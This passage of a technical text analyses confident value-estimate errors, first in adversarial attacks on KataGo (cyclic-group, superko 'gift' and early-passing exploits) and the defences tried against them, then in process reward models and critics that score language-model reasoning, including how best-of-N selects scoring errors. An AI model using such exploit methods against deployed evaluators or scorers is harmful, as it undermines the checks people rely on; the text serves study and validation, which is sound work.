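Wang and colleagues trained a second network, the attacker, to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The attacker learned from its own moves in games against that version, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network but had no access to the weights. The attacker loses to amateurs, and a public server ranked it at about novice level. Against KataGo, however, it learned to set up cyclic groups and capture them.

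In one game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. On move 20, the attacker started a small square group that looked dead, meaning it could not avoid capture. From move 74, the attacker used that group to help surround KataGo's stones, which had closed into a ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that the team's Go expert judged someone who had played for a few months might find. It didn't, and lost by 83.5 points.

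### From 91% to under 1% and back

*Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, records KataGo's estimates in another game, in which it used 4,096 visits per move:

| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |

The attacker captured the group on move 273, and KataGo's estimate stayed below 1% until it lost by 140.5 points. The swings came during a ko fight, in which players take turns recapturing a single stone and must play elsewhere between captures.

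Go involves no chance, so with best play from both sides every position is either won or lost, and only a mistake can change that. If all six estimates were right, the players would have made at least five decisive mistakes in 24 moves. Some of those mistakes may be real, because the attacker plays badly. But Wang and colleagues found that the attacker's own estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident, so some of KataGo's estimates were probably wrong. We couldn't detect this from the 99% estimate at move 268 alone, but a consistency test on the sequence would detect it.

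There is less warning in most games. KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before the capture. Such positions are so rare in ordinary play that a good average calibration score doesn't show whether KataGo's estimates are accurate in them.

### Win rates at larger search budgets

Without search, KataGo lost all 1,000 games to the attacker. With 4,096 visits per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. In 50-game tests, it lost 82% with a million visits and 72% with ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. With so few games, each of these last two figures is uncertain by about 12 points either way, so it's unclear whether going from one million to ten million visits helped.

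A lower loss rate with more search does not necessarily mean more accurate values. The attacker's search assumed that KataGo would play without searching, so it predicted KataGo's replies less accurately as KataGo searched more. KataGo may also have formed fewer rings when it searched more, without evaluating them any more accurately.

Wang and colleagues' Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits to an earlier, weaker attacker, and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. They then reran the search from those positions with larger budgets, which corrected some of these errors. KataGo's top choice was a winning move in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, and eight at 500,000.

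The final attacker, which had trained against opponents that used more search, was harder to refute. The researchers took five positions from games in which it had beaten KataGo at one million visits and reran the search with one billion. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. A very large search can therefore leave an error in place, but we can't estimate from these positions how often a billion visits would fail in general, because they all came from games KataGo had lost.

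### Why search may not repair a wrong value

Search uses the same value head at almost every position in the tree. If the value head is wrong about a ring of stones in the current position, it is probably wrong about the same ring five moves later. Averaging many estimates cancels independent errors, but these errors are all in the same direction. The search gets correct information only where it reaches the capture or a position close enough to it for the value head to be right.

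Finding those positions can take an enormous number of visits. Suppose the policy head gives probability 0.9 to the opponent's ordinary reply and 0.001 to a quiet move that begins the capture, and the value head returns 0.99 for KataGo after either move. Because the values are equal, only the exploration bonus matters, and the search first tries the quiet move after about 900 visits to the ordinary reply. If the capture needs a second such move, and the value is still 0.99 after the first, the search needs about 900 × 900, or 810,000, visits before it tries the second. A third raises the number to about 730 million. The example leaves out KataGo's special treatment of untried moves, and the real probabilities vary, but it shows why delaying the capture by a few moves can defeat a much larger search.

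Even when the search finds the refutation, the average value changes slowly. One correct 0 among 900 estimates of 0.99 lowers the average only to 0.989, so the search has to return to that line many times before KataGo's own move looks bad.

The games fit this account. Wang and colleagues counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the earliest possible capture in 25 games at low search and 25 at high search. The average was 6.4 moves at low search and 8.4 at high search, so attacks that beat a larger search tended to put the capture further away, where fewer lines of the search would reach it.

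Search can still help check a value estimate. If more visits change the estimate substantially, at least one of the two numbers is wrong, and the one with more search is usually the better guess. If the estimate stays the same, the check is much weaker, because both numbers rest on the same network and can share its errors, a problem that can also affect fitted Q evaluation. A more independent check is to play the position out against an opponent that knows how to exploit it.

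### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways to remove the weakness and trained new attackers against each. They measured compute in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one V100 chip running for a day.

Wu had already begun the first defence in December 2022, when 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began to start from positions based on the cyclic attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker won none of its 50 games against the May 2023 network, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against the December 2023 and May 2024 networks, and these did better still.

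The second defence repeats this contest. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest attacker in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. Finding new attacks took about 5,100 GPU-days in total, compared with about 280 for the defence. Tseng and colleagues tested the final network with the last attacker and with new ones trained without access to the intermediate versions.

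For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer instead of the convolutional network that KataGo uses. Each unit in a convolutional network combines information from a small neighbourhood of the board, while a transformer lets every part of the board exchange information directly with every other part. They estimated that after 563 GPU-days of self-play training, the transformer reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

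The results below include the cost of whatever network the attacker started from.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
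| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker, cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker, cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Fresh attacker, cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

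The defences made attacks harder. The fresh attacker that won 81% of its games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Training against known attacks also worked against those attacks. Wu added positions from two of the new attacks in February 2024, and by May their win rates had dropped from 65% to 3% and from 91% to 0% at the search budgets in the table. But only 293 more GPU-days of training, starting from an older attacker, then produced the cyclic attack that beat the May network. A tester who confirms that a value network now evaluates the known bad positions correctly has therefore learned little about how it evaluates close variants.

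The nine rounds of training also made the hardened network weaker in ordinary play, where it lost 66% of its games against the original. The transformer's result is harder to compare because its attacker used more than four times as much training compute in total as the transformer did. Most of that went into the original attack on KataGo, and the extra training against the transformer used less compute than training the transformer.

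### Rules that decide the result

The gift attack in the table exploits the superko rule rather than a ring. The rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two stones. Normally KataGo would then capture one back, but the attacker has arranged the board so that this would repeat an earlier position. One of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life, and KataGo loses.

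KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves those rules forbid. The input didn't help, possibly because it covers only the current position and the forbidden recapture comes two moves after the gift. Tseng and colleagues point out that the gift would gain KataGo nothing even without the rule. After they reported the attack, Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions. The gift attack works less well against large searches than the cyclic attacks do.

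An earlier attack by Wang and colleagues exploited the scoring rules. Human players usually agree at the end of a game which stones are dead, and remove them. Under the rules KataGo was using, which were among the most common in its training, stones stay on the board unless someone captures them, and a few enemy stones can spoil a large territory. The game ends when both players pass. The attacker left scattered stones in KataGo's territory and waited for KataGo to pass, which it did in 247 of 250 games when playing without search. After KataGo's last move, its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5% in every game, but it won only 1.2% of them. On average, it predicted a 134.5-point win when it was one move from an 86-point loss.

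A hard-coded rule against passing too early stopped this attack completely, which confirms that passing caused the losses. Repeating the same training against the version with this rule produced the cyclic attack.

### Explanations for the error

The simplest explanation is that these positions are too rare in self-play for training to correct the value head. KataGo trains only against opponents that play as it does, and cyclic groups are normally very rare in those games. The success of seeding a small fraction of games with these positions supports this explanation. The attacker's value head in the passing games also supports it, since it predicted a 98.6% win rate for the attacker when the true rate was 98.8%. The attacker's network is much smaller than KataGo's, so even a small network can judge these positions once it has trained on them.

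The later networks had trained on many cyclic positions and still lost to new ones that differed in the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it, differences that hardly matter to a human. Rarity therefore doesn't explain why the attacks come back. The losses suggest that KataGo's network has learned a way of judging groups that works in ordinary capturing races but doesn't transfer to rings. Tseng and colleagues cite a proposal by Wu that convolutional networks learn a local method for deciding whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on larger groups. For example, a network might count liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. Around a ring, the total could return to its starting point and include the same liberties twice, so a group in danger would look safe.

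Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that the ring itself matters. They built pairs of positions that differ by one or two stones, so that the ring is complete in one and broken in the other, but the best move and the fate of every group are the same. Many versions of KataGo gave very different estimates for the two positions. The network's internal signals also differed strongly in a few channels of its 26th layer, and training on cyclic positions changed the same channels. These results locate part of the error but don't show what computation produces it, so the double-counting idea remains a conjecture.

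A transformer, which doesn't depend on small neighbourhoods, failed too, which is evidence against the convolutional design being the cause. At 512 visits it lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only itself has little incentive to explore strange strategies, but they did not test a different training method. On this evidence, the errors survive ordinary training because the positions are rare, and adding examples fixes only some of them because what the network learns transfers poorly to other positions.

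### A corner problem and a chess fortress

Rare patterns other than cyclic groups also produce confident errors. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a search program to prove whether particular groups could survive, and examined seven of the 83 problems the program had solved. Three of the seven involved *ishinoshita* or a similar pattern. In *ishinoshita*, a rare technique, a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures in return on the points this leaves empty. The network was confident in the wrong player in two of these three problems. In one, it gave White a value of 0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1, although Black wins. In the other, it gave Black 0.99, which the search eventually corrected to −0.95.

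Search succeeded here because the problems are small. Each one ends when a particular group of stones is permanently safe or captured, so the search can reach the actual outcome. The program needed between about 23,000 and 520,000 positions to solve these two. Shih and colleagues suggest that the technique was too rare in the training data, but they didn't test this. Their network is far smaller than KataGo's, with 5 blocks of 64 filters against 40 of 256, and they trained it only on life-and-death problems. A full-sized Go network might judge the same positions correctly.

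In a chess fortress, the weaker side arranges its pieces so that the stronger side can't break through, and the game is a draw despite the difference in material. Searching deeper may not reveal the draw. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a tournament game in which the program Lc0 built a fortress against Stockfish. Stockfish scored the position at +7 in its own favour after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw. A score of +3 normally corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%.

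The error resembles KataGo's, but Stockfish is a different kind of system. It combines a very fast search with a small network, and its score is not a probability learned from the results of self-play. Search also fails for a different reason. In Go there is a capture to find, while in a fortress every line the search examines leaves the stronger side ahead in material, and the game is drawn only after a long period in which no progress is possible. Monroe and Chalmers' largest transformer gave the position a 76% chance of a draw, so a network can recognise such a pattern. But they had trained the network that Lc0 used in the game and chose the position to illustrate its strengths, so the example doesn't show that transformers are more reliable in general.

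### KataGo in 2026

The latest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues tested is from May 2024, the month in which KataGo began releasing stronger networks with a larger design. Training continues in 2026, and the latest major release added support for transformers. It is not known whether the current networks still give confident wrong estimates for new kinds of ring. There is reason to expect that some of these errors remain, because each earlier round of seeding stopped the known attacks but further training found others.

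In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the leading South Korean professional, reportedly beat KataGo 2–1 in a match with a two-stone handicap, starting each game with two extra stones on the board. The result surprised people who had thought KataGo was much further ahead of humans. Shin apparently didn't use a cyclic attack, and the result is weak evidence about KataGo's value estimates, because a strong player with a head start can win without the program ever misjudging a position badly.

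The Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team gave a strong KataGo-based program nine extra stones and still won by capturing a ring of its stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

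## Scoring language-model reasoning outside the domain it was trained on

An opponent has to steer KataGo into the positions that its value head misjudges. A model that scores written reasoning ends up outside its training distribution much more easily, because people train it on mathematics and then use it to judge answers in law or biology. It still returns a number between 0 and 1 for those answers, and people use that number to choose among answers, guide searches and train other models.

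### What a score for reasoning can mean

An outcome reward model gives one score to a finished solution and is trained on whether the final answer was right. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. A value model, or critic, predicts the chance that a particular language model will correctly finish an unfinished solution.

A process reward model (PRM), a value function and an outcome reward model can score the same text differently. Suppose a language model working on an olympiad problem writes down a true identity that leads nowhere. A PRM that judges correctness should score this step near 1, but if the model succeeds in only one of twenty attempts from there, the value is 0.05. If the model instead makes an arithmetic error that it notices and repairs seven times in ten, the PRM should score the step near 0, but the value is 0.7. An outcome reward model should score a repaired solution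 near 1.

Researchers use the term "process reward model" (PRM) both for models that score correctness and for models that estimate value. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, note that a process reward can be interpreted as a Q-value, and that estimating it accurately requires generating and labelling many complete responses. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe BiRM, which scores the correctness of past steps and also models the chance of future success. With most other PRMs, users have to check the training labels to learn which of the two the score represents.

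### Step labels that depend on a second model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, avoided the cost of human labels by defining a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer. A second language model writes eight continuations from each step, and a program checks their final answers. The soft label is the fraction of answers that are right, and the hard label is 1 if any answer is right and 0 otherwise. They trained their process reward model on the hard labels because these fit a standard language-model training program.

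The soft label is a Monte Carlo estimate of the completer's value, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and no discount. The hard label depends on the completer too. If the completer succeeds from a step with probability p, the step gets a hard label of 1 with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁸.

Suppose a step is labeled good if any of eight continuations reaches the correct answer. If the step contains a mistake from which a weak completer recovers 2% of the time and a stronger one 30% of the time, the weak completer labels it good 15% of the time and the stronger one 94% of the time. A weak completer can also mislabel a correct step in a hard problem. If it succeeds from that step only 2% of the time, it labels the step bad 85% of the time. The number of continuations matters as well. If each has a 10% chance of success, eight continuations give a good label 57% of the time, and 64 would do so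 almost always.

*Math-Shepherd* used LLemma-7B, a small mathematics model, as its completer, so the PRM's score is roughly the chance that this model would solve the problem at least once in eight tries. A low score on a much stronger model's solution may mean only that LLemma-7B would have failed to finish it.

*Athena* (2025) labels each step with a weak and a strong completer and keeps only the steps on which they agree. This removes labels that would change with the completer, but it probably also removes many correct steps in hard problems, because only the strong completer succeeds from those steps. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a PRM for writing software tests and labels most steps by the success rate after the step relative to the rate before it. Its labels therefore measure progress, so a step that keeps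 a poor solution poor may still count as positive.

Human correctness labels for reasoning steps don't depend on which model completes the solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, asked people to mark each step of a solution as positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was not, and neutral if it was ambiguous. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems.

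The labels don't depend on a completer, but the selection of solutions depends on other models. One language model wrote all the solutions, and according to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), about 95% of the data came from a second phase in which labellers saw the wrong-answer solutions that the current PRM scored highest. The dataset therefore contains many plausible mistakes but probably few flawed solutions that reach the right answer.

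A third source of labels is software that checks formal proofs. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to produce step labels, then trains a model that reads only ordinary-language proofs. *VeriBound* (2026) studies the resulting transfer problem. It trains a PRM with labels from tasks that formal tools can check, tests it on tasks that include general knowledge and everyday inference, and aims to bound the PRM's error on the test tasks.

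### From mathematics to other subjects

Most tests of transfer measure whether a process reward model (PRM) helps to pick the right answer from many solutions. Majority voting takes the most common final answer and uses no scores. Weighted majority voting adds up the scores of the solutions that share an answer and takes the answer with the largest total. Best-of-N takes the answer of the highest-scoring solution. A solution's score in these tests is usually the lowest score among its steps.

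Suppose three of five solutions answer 12, with scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, and two answer 15, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. Majority voting gives 12, but weighted voting gives 15, by a total score of 1.7 to 0.8, and so does best-of-N.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, tested mathematics PRMs on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subject categories. They used about 150 questions per category and took 16 solutions per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general model. One of the PRMs was Math-Shepherd's, and the other was Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, which they describe as trained on PRM800K. The table gives the accuracy of majority voting in per cent and the change in percentage points from weighting the votes by each PRM's scores:

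| Subject | Majority voting | Math-Shepherd | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Law | 35.9 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Biology | 75.4 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| All except mathematics | 56.6 | +0.4 | +0.7 |

The figures for single subjects are uncertain, because a gain of 1.3 points in law is only about two questions. The average over the other 13 categories is more reliable and is close to zero. Weighted voting understates how poorly the PRM does in these categories. If a PRM gave every solution the same score, weighted voting would return the majority answer, and the gain would be exactly 0. Best-of-N with the same PRM would pick a solution at random, which is usually less accurate than taking the majority answer.

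Zeng and colleagues then trained a PRM, VersaPRM, on several subjects. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 solutions to each of 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions, and a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, looked for the first wrong step in each solution. It found no error in 36,935 of the 84,098 solutions left after filtering. In law, VersaPRM gained 7.9% over majority voting, compared with 1.3% for Qwen's PRM. The 1.3% is higher than the 0.4 in the table, so the size of these gains evidently depends on the test settings.

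*ContextPRM* (2025) uses the same solutions but changes the labels and the input. The PRM receives the question, the previous step and the current step, and learns to judge whether the transition between the steps is sound. In nine subjects far from mathematics, including law, history and philosophy, weighted voting with ContextPRM gained 6.5% on average over majority voting, compared with 2.2% for VersaPRM and about 0.5% for the mathematics PRMs. In mathematics, ContextPRM scored 2.2% below VersaPRM. Outside mathematics, changing only the labels or only the input raised accuracy by about 1% over VersaPRM, while changing both raised it by 4.3%.

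Both PRMs trained on different questions from the same MMLU-Pro categories as the test, so these results don't show that either works in subjects it hasn't seen. A separate experiment in *ContextPRM* is closer to a test of transfer. It trains one PRM per subject and tests each on every subject. The average gain over majority voting was 3.6% for the PRM trained on psychology, 3.4% for philosophy, 2.9% for health, 1.7% for physics and 1.2% for history. VersaPRM, which trained on all the subjects, averaged 2.7%. The paper attributes the differences to how much logical argument each subject contains, but five averages are weak evidence for that. The single-subject PRMs also started from a model already trained on PRM800K, so their gains don't show transfer from one subject alone.

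One of the paper's examples also counts against the idea that the newer PRM judges only logical flow. The question is which vitamin the body needs to break down fatty acids by beta-oxidation. The right answer is riboflavin, but one solution claims it is biotin. VersaPRM scored that claim 0.98 and the final answer 1.00, while the newer PRM scored the claim 0.01. The claim follows naturally from the step before it, so the newer PRM could reject it only by using knowledge of biochemistry. It would not have this advantage in a subject whose facts it doesn't know.

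The labels in new subjects are also less reliable than the scores' two decimal places suggest. When Zeng and colleagues checked the solutions to 30 questions by hand, they agreed with 83% of the "no error" labels and 70% of the "error" labels. They estimate that about 75% of the dataset is labelled correctly, compared with roughly 80% for PRM800K. *ContextPRM* relabelled the data using a different language model and stricter criteria. It found an error in a quarter of the solutions that had passed, and placed the first error earlier in 57% of those already labelled as having one. The two automatic labellers often disagree, but this comparison doesn't show which is right.

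### Right answers reached by wrong steps

In easy mathematics, a solution with a right answer nearly always has sound steps, so a PRM can do well in training by predicting the final result. *ProcessBench* (2024) measured how often right answers come with wrong steps as problems get harder. People marked the first wrong step, if any, in solutions to problems at four levels of difficulty. Among solutions with a right final answer, the share that contained a wrong step was 3.5% at the easiest level, 18.8% at the next, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, a set of very hard competition problems. A scorer that judged steps by the final answer alone would therefore wrongly accept more than half of the right-answer solutions at the hardest level.

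The benchmark's task is to identify the earliest wrong step in each of 3,400 solutions or report that there is none. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the PRMs of the time generally failed on problems harder than those in the standard datasets. They often did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step. A PRM trained on the larger and more complex PRM800K did better than the others, which suggests that training data explained part of the failure.

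More recent evidence separates the two properties directly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write several solutions to each question from two mathematics sets and a programming set. They recorded whether the final answer was right and, separately, how valid the steps were, using human raters with help from arithmetic checkers and code execution. This gave four groups:

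| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound steps | Near ideal | Near miss |
| Flawed steps | Lucky guess | Fully bad |

They then scored the solutions with two PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K and R-PRM-7B, and with an outcome reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The scores correlated much more strongly with whether the final answer was right than with whether the steps were valid. Lucky guesses scored about as high as near-ideal solutions, and near misses scored about as low as fully bad ones.

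The outcome reward's result was certain in advance, because that reward is the final answer's correctness. Only the PRM results are informative, and a low score for a near miss is weaker evidence against a PRM than a high score for a lucky guess. A near miss may be sound until a slip in its last step. If a solution's score is the lowest of its step scores, a PRM that correctly detects the slip gives the whole solution a low score. A PRM that gives a lucky guess a high score must have scored at least one flawed step as sound.

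Labels from a completer could produce this pattern, since they reward any step from which the completer reaches the right answer. But one of the two PRMs, judging by its name, was trained on PRM800K's human labels, so completers can't be the whole explanation. The choice of solutions in PRM800K may contribute. If most flawed steps in the training data come from solutions with wrong answers, a PRM can learn to detect them from features of a wrong answer, which a lucky guess lacks. None of the sources discussed here tests this explanation by adding lucky guesses to the training data.

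The failure matters little to someone who wants only the right answer to a multiple-choice question, as long as the score tracks whether the final answer is correct. It matters more to someone checking a proof or looking for the step where a legal argument went wrong, because the score hardly measures whether individual steps are valid.

### Critics used to train language models

PPO, the actor-critic method discussed earlier, uses a critic to assign credit to parts of an answer. The reward comes only at the end, so the critic's estimates along the way indicate where the chances of success rose or fell. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* why many developers have dropped the critic. It is usually about as large as the model being trained, and a simpler method, GRPO, instead compares each answer's reward with the average for a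 group of answers to the same question. But GRPO gives every word in an answer the same credit, including the correct opening steps of an answer that later goes wrong.

*VinePPO* (2024) was an early attempt to assign credit to intermediate steps without a critic. It found that PPO's value networks often misjudged intermediate states and barely beat chance when ranking candidate next steps. It replaced the networks' estimates with the average result of several continuations sampled from each intermediate state. This consistently outperformed PPO on several mathematical tasks, which shows how much the critic's errors had hurt performance. The method doesn't make critics more accurate, and it requires more computation. Shan and colleagues estimate that with four continuations per segment of text, each training iteration takes 4.3 times as much computation as with PPO.

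Their own alternative, from April 2026, is a generative critic. A conventional critic outputs a value in a single pass through the network. The generative critic first writes out its reasoning about the partial solution, then gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10. As in their test of GPT-5, the prompt includes the size and average success rate of the model that wrote the solution. In training, the critic receives a reward of 1 − (r − v)², where v is its estimate and r is 1 if the solution ends correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance of success is p, the expected penalty is

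p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v²,

which is smallest at v = p, so the critic does best by reporting the true probability.

Shan and colleagues also ran the generative critic on the four test sets described earlier. These are the mean squared errors of both critics:

| Test set | Conventional critic | Generative critic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (familiar mathematics) | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
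| MATH-500 (easier) | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME 2024 (harder) | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| GPQA (science) | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

The generative critic was better on every set, and its advantage was larger on unfamiliar ones. Shan and colleagues conclude that it relies on patterns that transfer, while the conventional critic degrades as the data shift. The claim about the conventional critic doesn't fit the table, because that critic's error rises only on the easier set. Both critics do worst there, possibly because they carry over the low success rate of the training problems (0.29 in the paper's example prompt) and so underestimate the chances of success on easy ones. Signed errors would show whether they do, but the paper reports only squared errors.

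Conventional critics may do poorly partly because they estimate value in a single pass. Shan and colleagues trained critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The conventional critics had similar errors at every size, with large differences between random seeds, while the generative critics improved steadily with size. Shan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that some value functions need more sequential computation than a fixed-depth network can do in one pass. Writing out intermediate reasoning supplies that computation.

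More accurate values improved training only modestly. After 200 steps, the model trained with the generative critic averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks. PPO with a conventional critic averaged 50.9% over three runs, and GRPO averaged 50.0%. The generative critic's result comes from one run, and the best conventional run reached 51.2%.

An inaccurate critic does less damage in this role than an inaccurate PRM does as a source of reward. PPO multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by the final reward minus the critic's estimate b(s). The estimate's expected effect on the update is

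−b(s) Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = −b(s) ∇ Σ π(a|s) = 0,

because the probabilities of all actions always sum to 1. A wrong estimate therefore makes learning noisier but doesn't change what the model learns to do. This holds when the update uses the final reward itself, as it does in Shan and colleagues' experiments, and not when it bootstraps from later estimates.

A language model trained with process reward model (PRM) scores as rewards also learns to write whatever the PRM overrates, because the scores' errors become part of its objective. Such training can still work close to the PRM's training data. In *Math-Shepherd*, using PRM scores at each step as rewards raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on the competition-level MATH benchmark from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for an outcome reward model.

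### How choosing the best of N answers selects for scoring errors

Best-of-N takes a maximum over noisy scores, so the chosen solution's score tends to be too high, for the same reason as in Q-learning. When the scorer is used outside its training domain, the top-scoring solutions may also rank highest mainly because of scoring errors, and sampling more solutions can lower accuracy.

Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 10% of the time. A PRM scores every right solution 0.9 and nearly every wrong one 0.3, but a few wrong solutions contain something that misleads it, and these score 0.99. Best-of-N succeeds only if the sample contains a right solution and no misleading one. The table shows how often that happens when one wrong solution in 1,000 is misleading, as it might be in the PRM's own subject, and when one in 100 is, as it might be elsewhere:

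| Solutions sampled | 1 in 1,000 misleading | 1 in 100 misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 33% |
| 16 | 80% | 71% |
| 64 | 94% | 56% |
| 256 | 79% | 10% |

With four samples the two cases look the same, so a small test would not reveal the difference. With 256 samples, the PRM in the new subject does no better than a single random attempt, even though it ranks a right solution above a wrong one 99% of the time. The chosen solution's score can't be used to detect the failure, since it is at least 0.9 in all the 256-sample cases that matter and is usually 0.99 when the answer is wrong.

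Weighted voting is less vulnerable to a few misleading solutions with high scores. With 256 samples, the 26 or so right solutions contribute a total of about 23, and the two or three misleading ones add only about 1 each to their own answers. The right answer then wins unless about a third of the wrong solutions agree on the same wrong answer. That can happen when a question invites a common misconception, and majority voting then fails too.

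Searches that prune partial solutions choose which ones to keep at every step. The PRM for software tests, for example, scores all the candidate next steps and keeps the three highest-scoring paths, so a path with an overrated step can push out sound ones long before there is a final answer to check.

There is less measured evidence on selection than on average error. In the ranking test by Shan and colleagues described earlier, the conventional critic picked the better of two candidates 60% of the time and the generative critic 71%, compared with 50% by chance. With four candidates, they picked the best one 39% and 49% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. These rates don't show how much worse the wrong choices were, because the second-best candidate may be almost as good as the best. For someone who relies on selection, it is more useful to compare the average true value of the chosen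 candidates with that of all the candidates.

### Validating a scorer in a new domain

Suppose a company has a PRM trained on mathematics and wants to use it to choose among a language model's answers to questions about tax law. The following procedure tests whether the scores mean anything there:

1. Find out what the score predicts. The training labels determine whether it is the correctness of a step, the chance that some completer succeeds, or the correctness of the final answer. Check the direction as well. The PRM defined in *VeriBound* outputs the probability that a step is wrong, so a high score there is bad news.

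2. Collect questions from the new domain at several levels of difficulty, and generate solutions with the model that will be in use. Solutions from another model may contain different mistakes. Set aside some of the questions for the final test, and don't use them to choose thresholds or the way of combining step scores.

3. Get labels of the right kind. For a value model, run continuations from the partial solutions, as for any other critic. For a PRM that judges correctness, ask people who know the subject to mark the first wrong step, and hide the final answer from them until they have judged the steps. Zeng and colleagues found that their automatic labeller relied heavily on help. When they removed the reference answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from its prompt, its agreement with their own judgement on solutions labelled correct fell from 83% to 7%.

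4. Measure how far the labels can be trusted. Two experts should label some of the same solutions independently, because a PRM can't meaningfully agree with one expert more often than another expert does. Small audits leave a lot of uncertainty. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a PRM for answering questions with a search engine, reports 84% agreement between its automatic labels and a human audit of 50 trajectories. If each trajectory counted as one judgement, the standard error would be about 5 points. A second language model that applies the same rubric is a useful extra check, but it may share the first one's mistakes. In the software-testing audit, people corrected 46 of 450 labels.

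5. Fill all four groups from the study of process validity, with at least 50 solutions in each. Lucky guesses and near misses may be rare in a random sample, so they need a deliberate search. If lucky guesses score as high as sound solutions, the PRM is following the final answer. It may still be useful for choosing answers but not for checking arguments.

6. Compare the PRM with methods that don't need it. Weighted voting has to beat plain majority voting on the set-aside questions, and best-of-N has to beat it too. Include a version in which every solution gets the same score, since this shows how much of a gain comes from the voting.

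7. Test selection at the number of samples planned for real use, and at several smaller numbers. If accuracy peaks and then falls as the number grows, the PRM is selecting its own errors, and the peak marks the largest sample worth using.

8. Have the experts read the highest-scoring solutions to each question. This is the method that supplied most of PRM800K, applied to a test. In the example with 256 samples and one misleading solution in 100, reading the top three solutions to each of 30 questions would turn up about 59 misleading ones. Reading 90 solutions at random would turn up about one.

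9. Repeat steps 5 to 8 whenever the language model changes, and regularly if it trains on the PRM's scores. Training raises the share of misleading solutions, so a PRM that passed on the old model's answers may fail on the new model's.

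## Warning signs that a reading should be discarded

Validating a critic or a process reward model takes finished runs or expert labels, and someone who has to act on a reading may have neither. Several checks take less work and can be made as soon as the model returns a reading. Failing one is a reason to discard the reading, but passing is much weaker evidence in its favour, because every check misses some kinds of error.

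### Disagreement among several critics

A developer can train several critics on the same data from different random starting weights. Such a group is called an ensemble. Its disagreement in a state is the standard deviation of the members' estimates,

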